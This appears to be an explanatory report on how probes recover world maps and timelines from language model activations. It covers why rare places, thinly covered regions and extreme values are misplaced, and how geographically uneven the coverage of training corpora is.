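# Where world maps recovered from text lose accuracy: rare entities, underrepresented regions and extreme values

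## How a world map is recovered from text, and how its errors are scored

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. It learns from a body of text called its corpus, which contains trillions of words for a large model. Although many such models have never had a map or a calendar as input, researchers can estimate the latitudes and longitudes of places, and the dates of people and events, from the numbers these models compute while processing a name. The estimated coordinates form a recognisable map of the world when plotted together.

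Studies usually judge a world map recovered from text by one average score over thousands of names. That average can stay high even when the map is badly wrong about a seldom-mentioned town, a province of a poor country or a ruler of the ninth century BC. How this happens depends partly on the map's source and partly on how researchers score it.

### Why neighbouring places get similar vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) starts from the linguist J. R. Firth's 1957 remark that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". That company can be recorded in a table with a row and a column for every word in the corpus. Each cell counts co-occurrences, the times the two words appear near each other. The rows for Bergen and Stavanger both have high counts under *fjord*, *krone* and *ferry*, so they look alike even if no sentence names both cities. Methods such as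 GloVe and Word2Vec compress this information into a short list of numbers for each word, often 300 of them, and words with similar rows get similar lists. Such a list is called a static embedding because it stays the same in every context, so Paris in Texas and Paris in France share one.

The names of nearby places do appear in similar contexts. Hecht and Moxley's *Terabytes of Tobler* counted the links between articles about places in 22 language editions of Wikipedia. Two places within 50 km of each other were about 245 times as likely to have linked articles as two articles picked at random. This excess fell quickly with distance and was gone by about 650 km. A link puts one place's name into the text about the other, though that is not quite the same as a co-occurrence.

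Much of the context that place names share is less direct. Towns in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions, and the words for these appear around the towns' names. Barenholtz looked for ordinary words whose embeddings lie closest to the names of places at each edge of the map. British spellings such as *learnt* and *centred* are associated with eastern places, *ucla* and *purdue* with western ones, and *dengue* with southern ones. Single words correlate with a coordinate at up to 0.45, although none of them states one. Places in different countries can also share context. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) gives the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are mentioned together in writing about the bridge between them.

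The same goes for time, because contemporaries took part in the same events and writers describe them in the vocabulary of their era. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that how often two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them. They prove that in word-embedding models this kind of regularity determines the shape of the learned representations, with months forming a circle and years a smooth line. The shape persists even after they delete every sentence in which two months co-occur.

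The first maps recovered from text used little text. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, took samples of three to five million words from each of three American newspapers and computed how similar the contexts of 50 large US cities were. They then laid the cities out on a plane so that similar ones sat close together, without using their true coordinates. The layout correlated modestly with the real map, between 0.28 and 0.53 depending on the newspaper. In all three newspapers, the least-mentioned cities fitted worse than the most-mentioned ones, though the most-mentioned group held only five to seven cities. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, did something similar with Tolkien's novels and found that co-occurrences of city names predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth.

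### From a list of names to a map

Later work mostly uses a probe, a simple predictor trained to estimate a property such as latitude from embeddings or a model's internal activations. Liétard and colleagues probed early language models for the positions of 3,527 cities and got average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 km, so the probes could place a city only on roughly the right continent. Word2Vec did at least as well as the newer models.

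*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is the founding study for large models. It used Llama-2, a family of openly available models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Nearly every later probe of this kind follows its procedure.

The procedure starts from a list of names with known answers. The world dataset gives the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings. The historical-figures dataset gives the year of death of 37,539 people. Four smaller datasets cover the United States, New York City, artworks and news headlines.

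Each name then goes through the model, alone or after a short prompt. The model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the text. Gurnee and Tegmark save the activation at the last piece of the name. It has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. Unlike a static embedding, an activation depends on context, so the activation at *Paris* changes if *Texas* comes before it.

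Next comes the fitting of the probe, by a method with the name ridge regression. Stack the activations into a table $A$, one row per name, and the true coordinates into a table $Y$. The probe is a table of weights $W$ that turns the one into the other as nearly as possible:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit accidental patterns in the training names. The penalty shrinks the weights towards zero and, once the data have been centred, shrinks the predictions towards the average of the training set. Gurnee and Tegmark choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, keeping the value that would best predict training names left out of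 the fit one at a time.

The last step is to test the probe on held-out names, meaning names that were not used to fit it. The language model very probably saw these names in its own training, since they are Wikipedia subjects. The usual split is also random, so a test town in Poland has hundreds of Polish neighbours in the probe's training set; when Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries, accuracy fell. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, distinguish recall of places covered by the training data from prediction for areas outside it. They trained models on descriptions of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, and the way of writing locations that gave the best recall was not the one that worked best in withheld areas. A standard probe score mostly measures recall in their sense.

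The scores are high. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, and includes static embeddings for comparison. The static embeddings cover 85% to 98% of the names and are scored only on those.

| Read from | World places | Historical figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.497 | 0.496 | Barenholtz |
| Word2Vec | 0.560 | 0.421 | Barenholtz |
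| fastText | 0.590 | 0.574 | Barenholtz |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.881 | 0.785 | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.804 | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.835 | Gurnee and Tegmark |

A more flexible, non-linear probe does only slightly better (0.926 on places for the largest model). Gurnee and Tegmark take the results as evidence that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz replies that decoding alone cannot distinguish a world model from a rich record of word associations. On either interpretation, accuracy for a given place should depend on what the corpus contains about it, so this report does not need to settle the dispute.

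### What the scores measure

R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the true values:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

If three towns lie at latitudes 0°, 30° and 60°, and a probe places them at 10°, 30° and 50°, the squared errors add up to 200. The squared distances from the mean latitude of 30° add up to 1,800, so R² is 1 − 200/1,800, or 0.89. That is about what Llama-2 scores on world places, even though the probe in this example misplaces two of the three towns by 10°, or about 1,100 km. A probe that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

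The median error is the middle value when the errors are sorted by size, in kilometres for places and in years for dates. If five cities are out by 200, 300, 700, 900 and 6,000 km, the median is 700 km, and it would still be 700 km if the last city were 12,000 km out. The largest error does affect the mean, raising it to 1,620 km.

Gurnee and Tegmark add a third measure, the proximity error, because a 500 km error is serious on the US East Coast but small in Siberia. A place's proximity error is the share of other places whose predictions land closer to its true location than its own prediction does. If the probe puts Ghent 300 km from its true location, and 50 out of 1,000 predictions for other places fall within 300 km of the real Ghent, then Ghent's proximity error is 0.05. Random placement gives 0.5, and the largest Llama-2 averages 0.071 across countries under the ordinary split. In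 regions where the dataset has few places, few predictions land nearby, so a large error in kilometres can produce a small proximity error.

Good scores on any of these measures over a whole dataset can hide large errors for a small group of places. Suppose 100 places have latitudes with a standard deviation of 25°, and the probe places 95 of them within 3° of their true latitude but misses the other five by 30°, roughly the distance from Nairobi to Cairo. R² is still at least 0.91, and the median error is at most 3°. If all five places are in one country, the map is badly wrong for that country, but neither figure shows it.

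A milder version of this occurs in real data. Barenholtz split the held-out places by whether a standard set of Wikipedia-based vectors has an entry for them. The smallest Llama-2 model scored about 0.9 on both coordinates for places with an entry, about 0.7 for the tenth without one, and 0.88 overall. A missing entry is only a rough sign of thin coverage, since a spelling mismatch could also cause it, but any group that small would have little effect on the overall score.

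Which map is better can also depend on the measure. On the places with entries, the 2.8-billion-parameter model in Pythia, an older family of open models, reaches an R² of 0.77 for latitude and 0.81 for longitude. The Wikipedia-based vectors reach 0.79 on both, so the two are about equal by R². But Barenholtz reports a median error of 1,192 km for Pythia and 2,448 km for the vectors. If the total squared error is about equal and Pythia's typical error is half as large, then more of Pythia's error must come from a minority of places with very large errors. R² is also insensitive to fine detail. A predictor that puts every place at the average position of its country reaches 0.96, well above any model in the table.

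R² is also hard to compare between groups because it depends on the spread of the true values in each group. Among historical figures, the smallest Llama-2 scored 0.82 on people with an entry and 0.68 on people without. Barenholtz points out that part of the drop comes from the narrower spread of death years in the second group, which have a standard deviation of 396 years, against 482 in the first. From these figures, the root-mean-square error works out to about 205 years for the first group and 224 for the second, a difference of about a tenth, which is much smaller than the drop in R² suggests. Errors in years or kilometres are safer for such comparisons, and gaps between regions or periods need some caution when a study reports only R².

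A low score can also have more than one cause. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small models on a statistical task for which one can calculate the best R² that the input allows. When the data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of what was available (0.78 before, 0.82 after), so the drop came from the data rather than the models. For a real town, one can only estimate this limit, and a poor placement may mean that the corpus holds too little about the town for any model to do better, or that the model failed to retain what was there.

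### What the standard dataset leaves out

Gurnee and Tegmark built the world dataset from DBpedia, a database that draws on Wikipedia, and matched each place to its English Wikipedia article. They used page views as a proxy for whether a language model should be expected to know of a place, and dropped every place whose article had fewer than 5,000 views over 2018–2020, or between four and five a day. This filter is sensible for testing whether models have a map, but it is a serious limitation for studying where the map fails, because it removed the rarest places before any scoring began. The published scores of 0.88 to 0.91 therefore cover only places that English-speaking readers look up.

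The filter probably affects regions unevenly. English page views follow the interests of English readers, so a village in Kent could pass while a much larger town in Mozambique fails. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that their data lean towards the English-speaking world and include many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. Barenholtz gives counts by continent for the places whose names GloVe covers: 9,953 in the Americas, 9,614 in Europe, 7,104 in Asia, 3,526 in Oceania and 2,406 in Africa. Africa has over a billion people but supplies only about 7% of the places. This weakens the African part of the map, because the probe has fewer African examples to learn from and African errors carry little weight in the total.

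For historical figures, Gurnee and Tegmark instead kept the 350 most famous people who died in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They judged fame by the ID number of each person's entry in the database Wikidata, which they acknowledge is an imperfect measure. Three thousand years at 350 people a decade would make 105,000 people, but the dataset has 37,539. Most decades must therefore have fallen short of the cap, and in those decades the fame filter can have removed hardly anyone. Recent figures had to be famous to be included, while many early ones only had to be on record. Early figures in the dataset are therefore more likely to be obscure, which complicates any claim about the effect of either early dates or obscurity.

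### Three ways to be badly placed

A rare entity is a place or person that the corpus seldom mentions, so its vector is based on only a few sentences. A railway halt in rural England is one example, even though the corpus contains a great deal of text about England.

In other cases, the corpus may cover the whole surrounding region thinly, so that even the names of neighbouring places and the vocabulary they share are sparse. English text mentions Lagos often but rarely mentions most of the towns around it. This is the usual concern about the Global South (the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) and about places that people write about mainly in languages other than English.

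Errors can also arise because the true value lies at an end of the scale. Cleopatra is as famous as anyone in the historical dataset, but she died in 30 BC, and a probe that pulls its predictions towards the average will tend to date her death too late.

Rare names, thin regional coverage and extreme coordinates often occur together. A small town in southern Chile is rarely mentioned in English text, lies in a thinly covered region and sits near the bottom of the map. A careful study can still separate the three factors because they predict different errors. If only frequency matters, African and European towns with the same number of mentions should be placed equally accurately. If regional coverage also matters, a gap should remain between them. Extreme values should affect the direction of the error as well as its size, with predictions falling too close to the middle of the scale. Comparing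 average errors by continent, as many studies do, cannot distinguish these effects.

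## Why theory expects rare names and extreme values to be misplaced

One can recover a map from text because nearby places appear in similar contexts. Karkada and colleagues formalize this argument for word embeddings. In the ideal form of the argument, a name's frequency does not affect its position, so uneven errors must come from departures from the ideal in real text and real models.

### How co-occurrence becomes a map

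The argument rests on an assumption about any two places $i$ and $j$:

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \, C(d_{ij})$$

Here $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the frequencies of the two names, $P_{ij}$ is how often they co-occur, and $C$ depends only on the distance $d_{ij}$ between the places. The product $P_iP_j$ is how often the names would co-occur by chance. If $C$ is 3 at 100 km, any two places 100 km apart co-occur three times as often as they would by chance, whether they are capitals or villages, in Belgium or Bolivia.

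Word embeddings compress a table with one entry for each pair of words:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} = \frac{2(C-1)}{C+1}$$

An entry can range from −2 to 2. It is 0 for a pair that co-occurs at the chance rate and 1 when $C = 3$. The frequencies cancel, so the entry depends only on distance.

A table of this kind can be broken down into waves across the map. The strongest waves vary gradually, for instance from one coast of the United States to the other, and the weaker ones vary over shorter distances. Karkada and colleagues find the gradual patterns for the 48 contiguous US states in word embeddings and in Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. A probe recovers longitude by adding the waves in the right proportions, and each additional wave makes the result more precise. On a two-dimensional map, however, the bound that Karkada and colleagues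 prove on the squared error falls only as one over the square root of the number of waves, so halving the bound takes four times as many waves.

In an infinitely large corpus that obeyed the assumption, a hamlet would be placed as accurately as Paris, but real text is less regular. The proofs cover evenly spaced points, such as months, years or the squares of a grid. Karkada and colleagues expect only the broad pattern to hold for unevenly scattered places. Their embeddings include only the 25,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia, so their tests don't directly measure how accurately rare names are placed.

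For a world map, the weakest assumption is probably that $C$ is the same everywhere. Even for months, this holds only approximately. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, found that the interval between two months accounts for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence in a Wikipedia sample. Exceptions are more likely for places. If English text mentions the cities of West Africa mostly in lists of African cities, distance will have little effect on their co-occurrence, and the recovered map will place them too close together. Heavy coverage can also cause distortion. Karkada and colleagues see kinks in the recovered timeline at the two world wars, which they attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars.

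Edges are a problem even when coverage is perfectly even. In their calculations for square grids of points, the centre of the grid comes out faithfully and the edges come out distorted. A point in the middle has neighbours on all sides to fix its position, while a point at the edge has them on one side only. Storan and colleagues extend the theory to a full sphere, which has no edge, but inhabited land does end, in Tierra del Fuego for example, and so does recorded history. (Longitude has a further difficulty, the break at 180°, which comes from the numbering and not from the text.)

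Regional coverage matters because other words help to place a name. Months still form a circle after every month–month co-occurrence is deleted, because words such as *ski* and *hurricane* are also seasonal. Ten seasonal words are enough to put the months in order, whereas the words *one* to *seventeen* don't help. With $H$ seasonal words, the error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{H}$. For places, the names of rivers, dishes, newspapers and neighbouring towns play the same role. Fewer of these names appear in text when a region is thinly covered, which is a reason to expect even frequent place names there to be poorly placed.

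### Few mentions make noisy counts

A corpus gives only counts, which are estimates of the true co-occurrence rates. If the expected count is $m$ and the mentions are independent, the actual count typically differs from it by about $\sqrt{m}$, so the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{m}$. This error is 1% for a count of 10,000, 10% for 100 and 50% for 4.

Suppose the word *harbour* appears near one in 50 mentions of a certain port, three times the chance rate of one in 150. The correct table entry is then 1. With 5,000 mentions of the port, the expected count is 100, give or take 10, and the entry will usually be between 0.92 and 1.07. With 50 mentions, the expected count is 1. There is a 36% chance that *harbour* never appears near the port, in which case the entry drops to −2, the lowest possible value, even though the true association is positive. If the word happens to appear twice, the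 entry is 1.43. A rare name's row in the table consists largely of such chance errors. The problem is worse in practice because mentions in the same article share a context and so are not independent evidence.

A correlation is useful only if it stands out from this noise. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) build a theory of learning on that comparison in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. In a corpus of $P$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the noise in a measured correlation falls as $1/\sqrt{P}$, so a model needs four times as much text to use a correlation half as strong. Together with one other measured property of the text, this let them predict how fast small language models improve with more training data on two corpora, without fitting any free parameters. Their calculation treats the vocabulary as a whole, but for a single village the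 relevant sample is the passages that mention it, which can be very few even in a corpus of trillions of words.

Storan and colleagues computed embeddings of stars and other celestial objects from a small sample, four old astronomy books totalling 131,000 tokens, and compared the recovered positions with the real sky. The median cosine between an object's recovered and true directions was 0.68, an angle of about 47°. An idealised model with perfectly symmetric statistics predicts errors of about this size for so little text, so the small sample could explain the poor placement without any fault in the method.

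Large language models learn from the same passages without building a table of counts. Training adjusts the model's parameters a little after each batch of text. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that the expected adjustment for a fact is proportional to the fact's frequency. Rare names are also at a disadvantage because the model's input is split into tokens. A common name is often a single token, while a rare one may be four or five fragments that also occur in unrelated words.

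### Why weak evidence pulls predictions towards the average

Noise alone should scatter rare places in all directions. They should also drift towards the middle of the map because of how a good predictor handles noisy evidence.

Treat each mention of a place as one noisy reading of its latitude. Real mentions are nothing so tidy, but the simplification keeps the essential trade-off. Let the true latitudes of all places have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, let a single reading have a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\bar{x}$ be the average of the $n$ readings for one place. The random error of $\bar{x}$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Now consider predictions that go some fraction $w$ of the way from the general mean to the readings:

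$$\text{prediction} = \mu + w(\bar{x} - \mu)$$

With $w = 1$ the predictor trusts the readings completely, and with $w = 0$ it ignores them and always answers with the mean. Averaged over all places, the squared error is

$$(1-w)^2\tau^2 + w^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between places and the second is the cost of believing noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best compromise:

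$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

This pull towards the mean is called shrinkage. For example, suppose the world mean latitude is 30°, $\tau = 25°$ and $\sigma = 50°$, and a place lies at −35°, about as far south as Buenos Aires. With 100 mentions, $\sigma^2/n$ is 25 and $w$ is 625/650, or 0.96, so the expected prediction is −32.5°. With four mentions, $\sigma^2/n$ is 625 and $w$ is 0.5, so the expected prediction is −2.5°, about 3,600 km too far north. The table adds two northern places for comparison.

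| Mentions | $w$ | Place at 35° | Place at 60° | Place at −35° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 34.8° | 58.8° | −32.5° |
| 25 | 0.86 | 34.3° | 55.9° | −26.0° |
| 4 | 0.50 | 32.5° | 45.0° | −2.5° |
| 1 | 0.20 | 31.0° | 36.0° | 17.0° |

The expected shift is $(1-w)$ times the distance from the mean, so among places with the same number of mentions, those with the most extreme values move furthest. Extreme here means far from the mean. If the mean is 30° north, a place at 30° south moves twice as far as one at 60° north.

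A method that minimises average error will shrink its readings, even though this makes them less accurate for outliers. At four mentions, the unshrunk readings have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 25° wherever the place is. Shrinkage lowers this to about 18° over all places but raises it to about 35° for the place at −35°.

Estimates may be pulled toward a regional average instead of the world's. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained small language models on a table of real companies that included their longitudes. The models could sometimes give the right longitude for a company they had never seen if its name contained the name of a region and the training data had other companies from that region. Something similar should happen with towns. If the few passages about a town make its country obvious, the country's mean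 and spread replace the world's. Suppose the country has a mean latitude of −32° and a standard deviation of 6°. With four mentions, $w$ is only 0.05, and the estimate for the town at −35° is −32.2°, less than 3° off. But the estimate for a town at −50° in the same country is −33°, an error of about 1,900 km. The map then has countries in the right places but bunches their rare towns together in the middle. R² would barely fall, because if every country had a spread of 6°, placing each town at its country's mean latitude would still give an R² of 1 − 36/625, or 0.94.

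Next-word training also rewards this kind of fallback. Badhe and colleagues note that for a rare fact, a model can often lower its average error by predicting a generic continuation instead of the true one. But not every fallback leads to an average. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of factual recall, cites work on "knowledge overshadowing", in which frequent knowledge suppresses the retrieval of related but rarer facts. A model might therefore place Santiago, a city in the Philippines, somewhere near Chile. Shrinkage would not cause this large error, because it never moves a place past the mean.

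### One probe has one slope

A linear probe cannot give each place its own $w$, as the formula does, because it applies the same weights to every name and has no information about how often the name occurred. The ridge penalty used to fit the probe pulls predictions toward the average location, but it follows the same rule for every place, whether Paris or a hamlet.

If half the places have 100 mentions and half have four, and each activation carries the average of its readings, the average noise variance is (25 + 625)/2 = 325. The best single slope is then 625/(625 + 325), or 0.66. The expected prediction for places at −35° would be −13°, whether famous or obscure. Predictions for the obscure ones would scatter more widely around that value, but they would not be closer to the mean on average.

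If a linear probe does pull rare places further toward the center of the map than famous ones, the activations of rare names must vary less with true latitude along the direction the probe uses for latitude. This is plausible because a model that has learned little about a town can encode little about its latitude beyond what it infers from the country or the sound of the name. Plotting predicted against true latitude separately for common and rare names would test this. A flatter line for the rare names means a weaker signal, while equally steep lines with more scatter for the rare names mean that the activations are noisy but the signal is intact.

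### What a model with limited capacity learns first

A model may also fail to retain information that the text does contain. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) show that simple embedding models learn one component at a time until their capacity is full. If the broad waves of the map are the strongest components, the model will learn them before the fine ones.

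Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a general version of this. They suppose that a model learns separate pieces, such as facts or small skills, which they call quanta. Some quanta are needed far more often than others, and the $k$-th most often needed is used with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A model that reduces its average error as fast as possible learns them in order from most to least frequent.

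The model's size and the amount of training text then limit which quanta it can learn. If each quantum occupies $c$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/c$ of them. If the model needs at least $T$ examples to learn a quantum, it can learn only those with a frequency above $T/D$ from a corpus of $D$ examples. With $\alpha = 0.083$, the value Michaud and colleagues measured on the Pythia models, a model with ten times the parameters could learn quanta about 12 times rarer, given enough text. With ten times the text, a model could learn quanta ten times rarer, given enough parameters.

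This works well on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, where networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, each at a fairly definite network size. But in the Pythia language models, predictions of most individual tokens improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as many quanta contributing to each prediction. A town's location may well be learned in the same way, first the continent, then the country and then the province. If so, accuracy on rare towns should improve gradually as models grow.

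Coordinates take up very little of a model's capacity. Picking out one square kilometre of the Earth's surface takes about 29 bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports an estimate that models store 2 bits per parameter for facts they have seen 1,000 times and 1 bit for facts seen 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, the 39,585 places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset would need fewer than 600,000 parameters, and even ten million places would need only 2% of a model with 7 billion. The capacity argument is therefore that places must share the parameters with everything else in the corpus, and rare places have low priority.

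Lu and colleagues observed this competition with longitudes. When they trained a model on company longitudes and book authors together, the more frequent kind of fact crowded out the other. Training order mattered even more. A model trained only on longitudes recalled 21% of them exactly, and after further training on authors it recalled none. A fact that appears early in training and seldom afterwards could be lost in the same way. The models were small, with at most half a billion parameters, and learned from bare facts in a fixed format. A longitude also had to match digit for digit, so a model that failed could still have learned the right city.

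Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain why more text may not help a small model learn rare tasks. They prove that in a simplified model with room for $N$ features, the best solution keeps the $N$ features with the largest product of frequency and strength. The model can therefore keep minor details of a common task and leave out a rare one, however long it trains. To show how this happens, they withheld a rare task for a while and then supplied the missed examples all at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small networks learned a little from each batch, but updates from the common tasks erased it before the next batch arrived. Larger networks retained enough between batches to keep improving.

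Huang and colleagues repeated the test in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters by adding artificial tasks to ordinary training text. In one task, which is close to the subject of maps and timelines, the models saw pairs of arbitrary tokens with a label for which ranked higher, and had to work out the hidden order of 100 tokens. When examples were rare, only the larger models learned the order, and their activations contained it as positions along a line. All 100 tokens were equally common within the task, so the experiment resembles a whole region with thin coverage more than a single obscure town in a well-covered region. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for much longer than usual.

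### What larger models and more text should change

These accounts overlap, and more than one can be true of the same town. They do lead to different expectations.

| Account | Larger model, same text | More text of the same kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted geometry | Some gain, as finer waves fit | Less noise, but the distortion stays | Places at the edge as accurate as central ones of equal frequency |
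| Noisy counts | Little gain for the rarest names | All errors fall by the same factor | Errors that do not depend on mentions within a region |
| Shrinkage | Little gain, unless the model gets more from each mention | The inward pull weakens for everyone | Rare places that scatter but do not lean towards an average |
| Limited capacity | Rarer names become learnable | Little gain once the model is full | Small models that match large ones on rare names after enough training |

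More text can narrow the absolute gap in error between rare and common names while raising the ratio of their errors. Suppose the corpus grows fourfold with its composition unchanged. If counting noise is the only source of error, every error halves, so the absolute gap halves too and the ratio stays the same. In the worked example of shrinkage, the place at −35° was off by 2.5° with 100 mentions and by 32.5° with four. With 400 and 16 mentions, it is off by 0.6° and 13°. The absolute gap falls from 30° to about 12°, but the error ratio rises from 13 to 20.

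The predictions for larger models are less clear. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that larger models memorise faster, even when the data have no statistical structure to exploit, so they may learn more from each mention of a name. This would mean a smaller $\sigma$ in the shrinkage formula, and accuracy on rare names would improve with model size even if capacity had never been the limit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes larger models as knowing rarer facts, which could result from either greater capacity or learning more per mention. Training a small model for much longer on the same text would separate the two explanations. If it caught up with larger models on rare names, it already had enough capacity for them.

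## Corpus counts: what happens to names the text seldom mentions

If models misplace rare names because the training text contains little evidence about them, their errors should be larger for places mentioned less often. To check this, researchers need to count how often the text mentions each place and compare the counts with what the model has learned. Most developers keep their corpora private, so much of what is known about coverage comes from public sources that feed into them, above all Wikipedia and the open web.

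### How unevenly text covers the world

Many Wikipedia articles about places have map coordinates, so they are easy to count by region. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia* (2014) maps these articles across 44 language editions as of November 2012. Africa had 14% of the world's people but about 2.6% of the articles. Half of the articles were about places inside a circle around western and central Europe. Articles inside the circle averaged 419 words, compared with 455 outside it, so Europe's advantage was in the number of places with articles. African coverage has grown considerably since then but still trails Europe's.

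Most of the text in a large corpus comes from the wider web. Dunn (2020), in *Mapping Languages*, sorted text from 147 billion pages of Common Crawl, a public web archive, by the country code in each page's address, such as .fr or .ke. After cleaning, 423 billion words remained. Western Europe has 5.7% of the world's population but supplied 33.65% of the words, while all of Africa supplied less than 2%.

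Between an earlier version of Dunn's corpus, which had 16.6 billion words, and the larger later one, text from sub-Saharan Africa grew from about 0.4 billion words to 5.9 billion. Its share nevertheless fell from 2.55% to 1.39%, while Western Europe's rose from 14.5% to 33.65%. Better collection methods caused part of this shift, but a bigger corpus can evidently give a town in Mali many more mentions while leaving it further behind a town in France. Dunn's figures omit .com addresses, which understates the United States, and they show where a text was published, which is not always the place it describes.

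Studies of image captions come closer to counting the place names themselves. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took English captions that mention common things, such as houses and flags, from three collections used to train image models, and worked out which country each caption referred to. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together accounted for 48.0% of the samples, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated at 0.82 with its gross domestic product (GDP). Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, made a similar count in five image–text collections and found an average correlation with GDP of 0.78. There are exceptions, such as Iceland, which was the most-mentioned country in one of the five. Shares also depend on the language of the text, and South America accounted for 26.4% of the Spanish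 captions that Basu and colleagues examined.

The datasets that researchers use to test language systems have similar gaps. *Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) linked the names in four sets of questions to countries. GDP alone explained between 51% and 56% of the variation in how often a country appeared, and population alone explained between 27% and 40%. One widely used set, SQuAD, had no names from 93 countries and territories. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,462 records of datasets from papers on language processing and found none explicitly tied to 39 of the world's 197 countries. Only 18.2% of the records named a country clearly enough to count, so some of the 39 may be missing because of poor documentation. Gaps in test data make it less likely that anyone will notice when a model misplaces a Chadian town, though they don't cause the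 error.

Coverage follows wealth so closely that comparing rich and poor regions largely means comparing well-covered and thinly covered ones. Researchers therefore have to look at how often the corpus mentions each name to find out whether coverage, rather than wealth, explains differences in accuracy.

### Rare country names in BERT

The first comparisons of this kind used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, so researchers can estimate fairly well how often a given word appeared in it. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and it splits any other word into pieces. *Andorra*, for example, becomes *And* and *orra*.

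*Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) reports that 39% of North American cities with more than 100,000 people have their own entry in BERT's vocabulary. The figure is 27% in Europe and below 6% on every other continent. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) compares how BERT splits the names of 193 countries with how often those names occur in its training text. Names that BERT keeps whole occurred about 75,000 times on average, those split into three pieces about 8,700 times, and those split into four or more about 4,300 times. Frequency accounts for 38% of the variation in the number of pieces. The relationship would probably be tighter if BERT did not also split common two-word names, such as *United States*.

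Rare country names also lie closer together in BERT, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The rarest tenth of the whole-word names averaged a similarity of 0.610 to one another, against 0.582 for the most frequent tenth. France had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59. Frequency explains only 8% of the variation in how similar a country is to the rest, so these examples make the effect look stronger than it is.

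The differences between the vectors for rich and poor countries persisted when Zhou and colleagues put every country's name into the same sentences, such as one about wanting to visit the country and try its food. They did this to test whether the vectors merely reflect the different kinds of sentence people write about rich and poor countries. BERT computes a new vector for a name each time it occurs, and across these identical sentences the vectors for African, Central American and Oceanian countries spread over a region 12% to 13% smaller in radius than those for North American countries. BERT apparently mixes less of the surrounding sentence into the vector of a rare name.

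This bunching resembles, but is distinct from, the pull towards an average that theory predicts for weak evidence. Two vectors can be similar because the countries are neighbours, or because Wikipedia describes both in the same formulaic way. Neither paper estimated coordinates, so their results don't show whether the bunched countries would also appear too close together on a map.

In their 2022 work, Zhou and colleagues hid country names in Wikipedia sentences and had BERT predict them. BERT was right 42% of the time for countries mentioned often in its training text and 26% for those mentioned rarely. A country's frequency in that text correlated at 0.82 with its GDP, so the countries BERT predicted least accurately were mostly poor.

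### Counting pairs of names in OLMo and GPT-J

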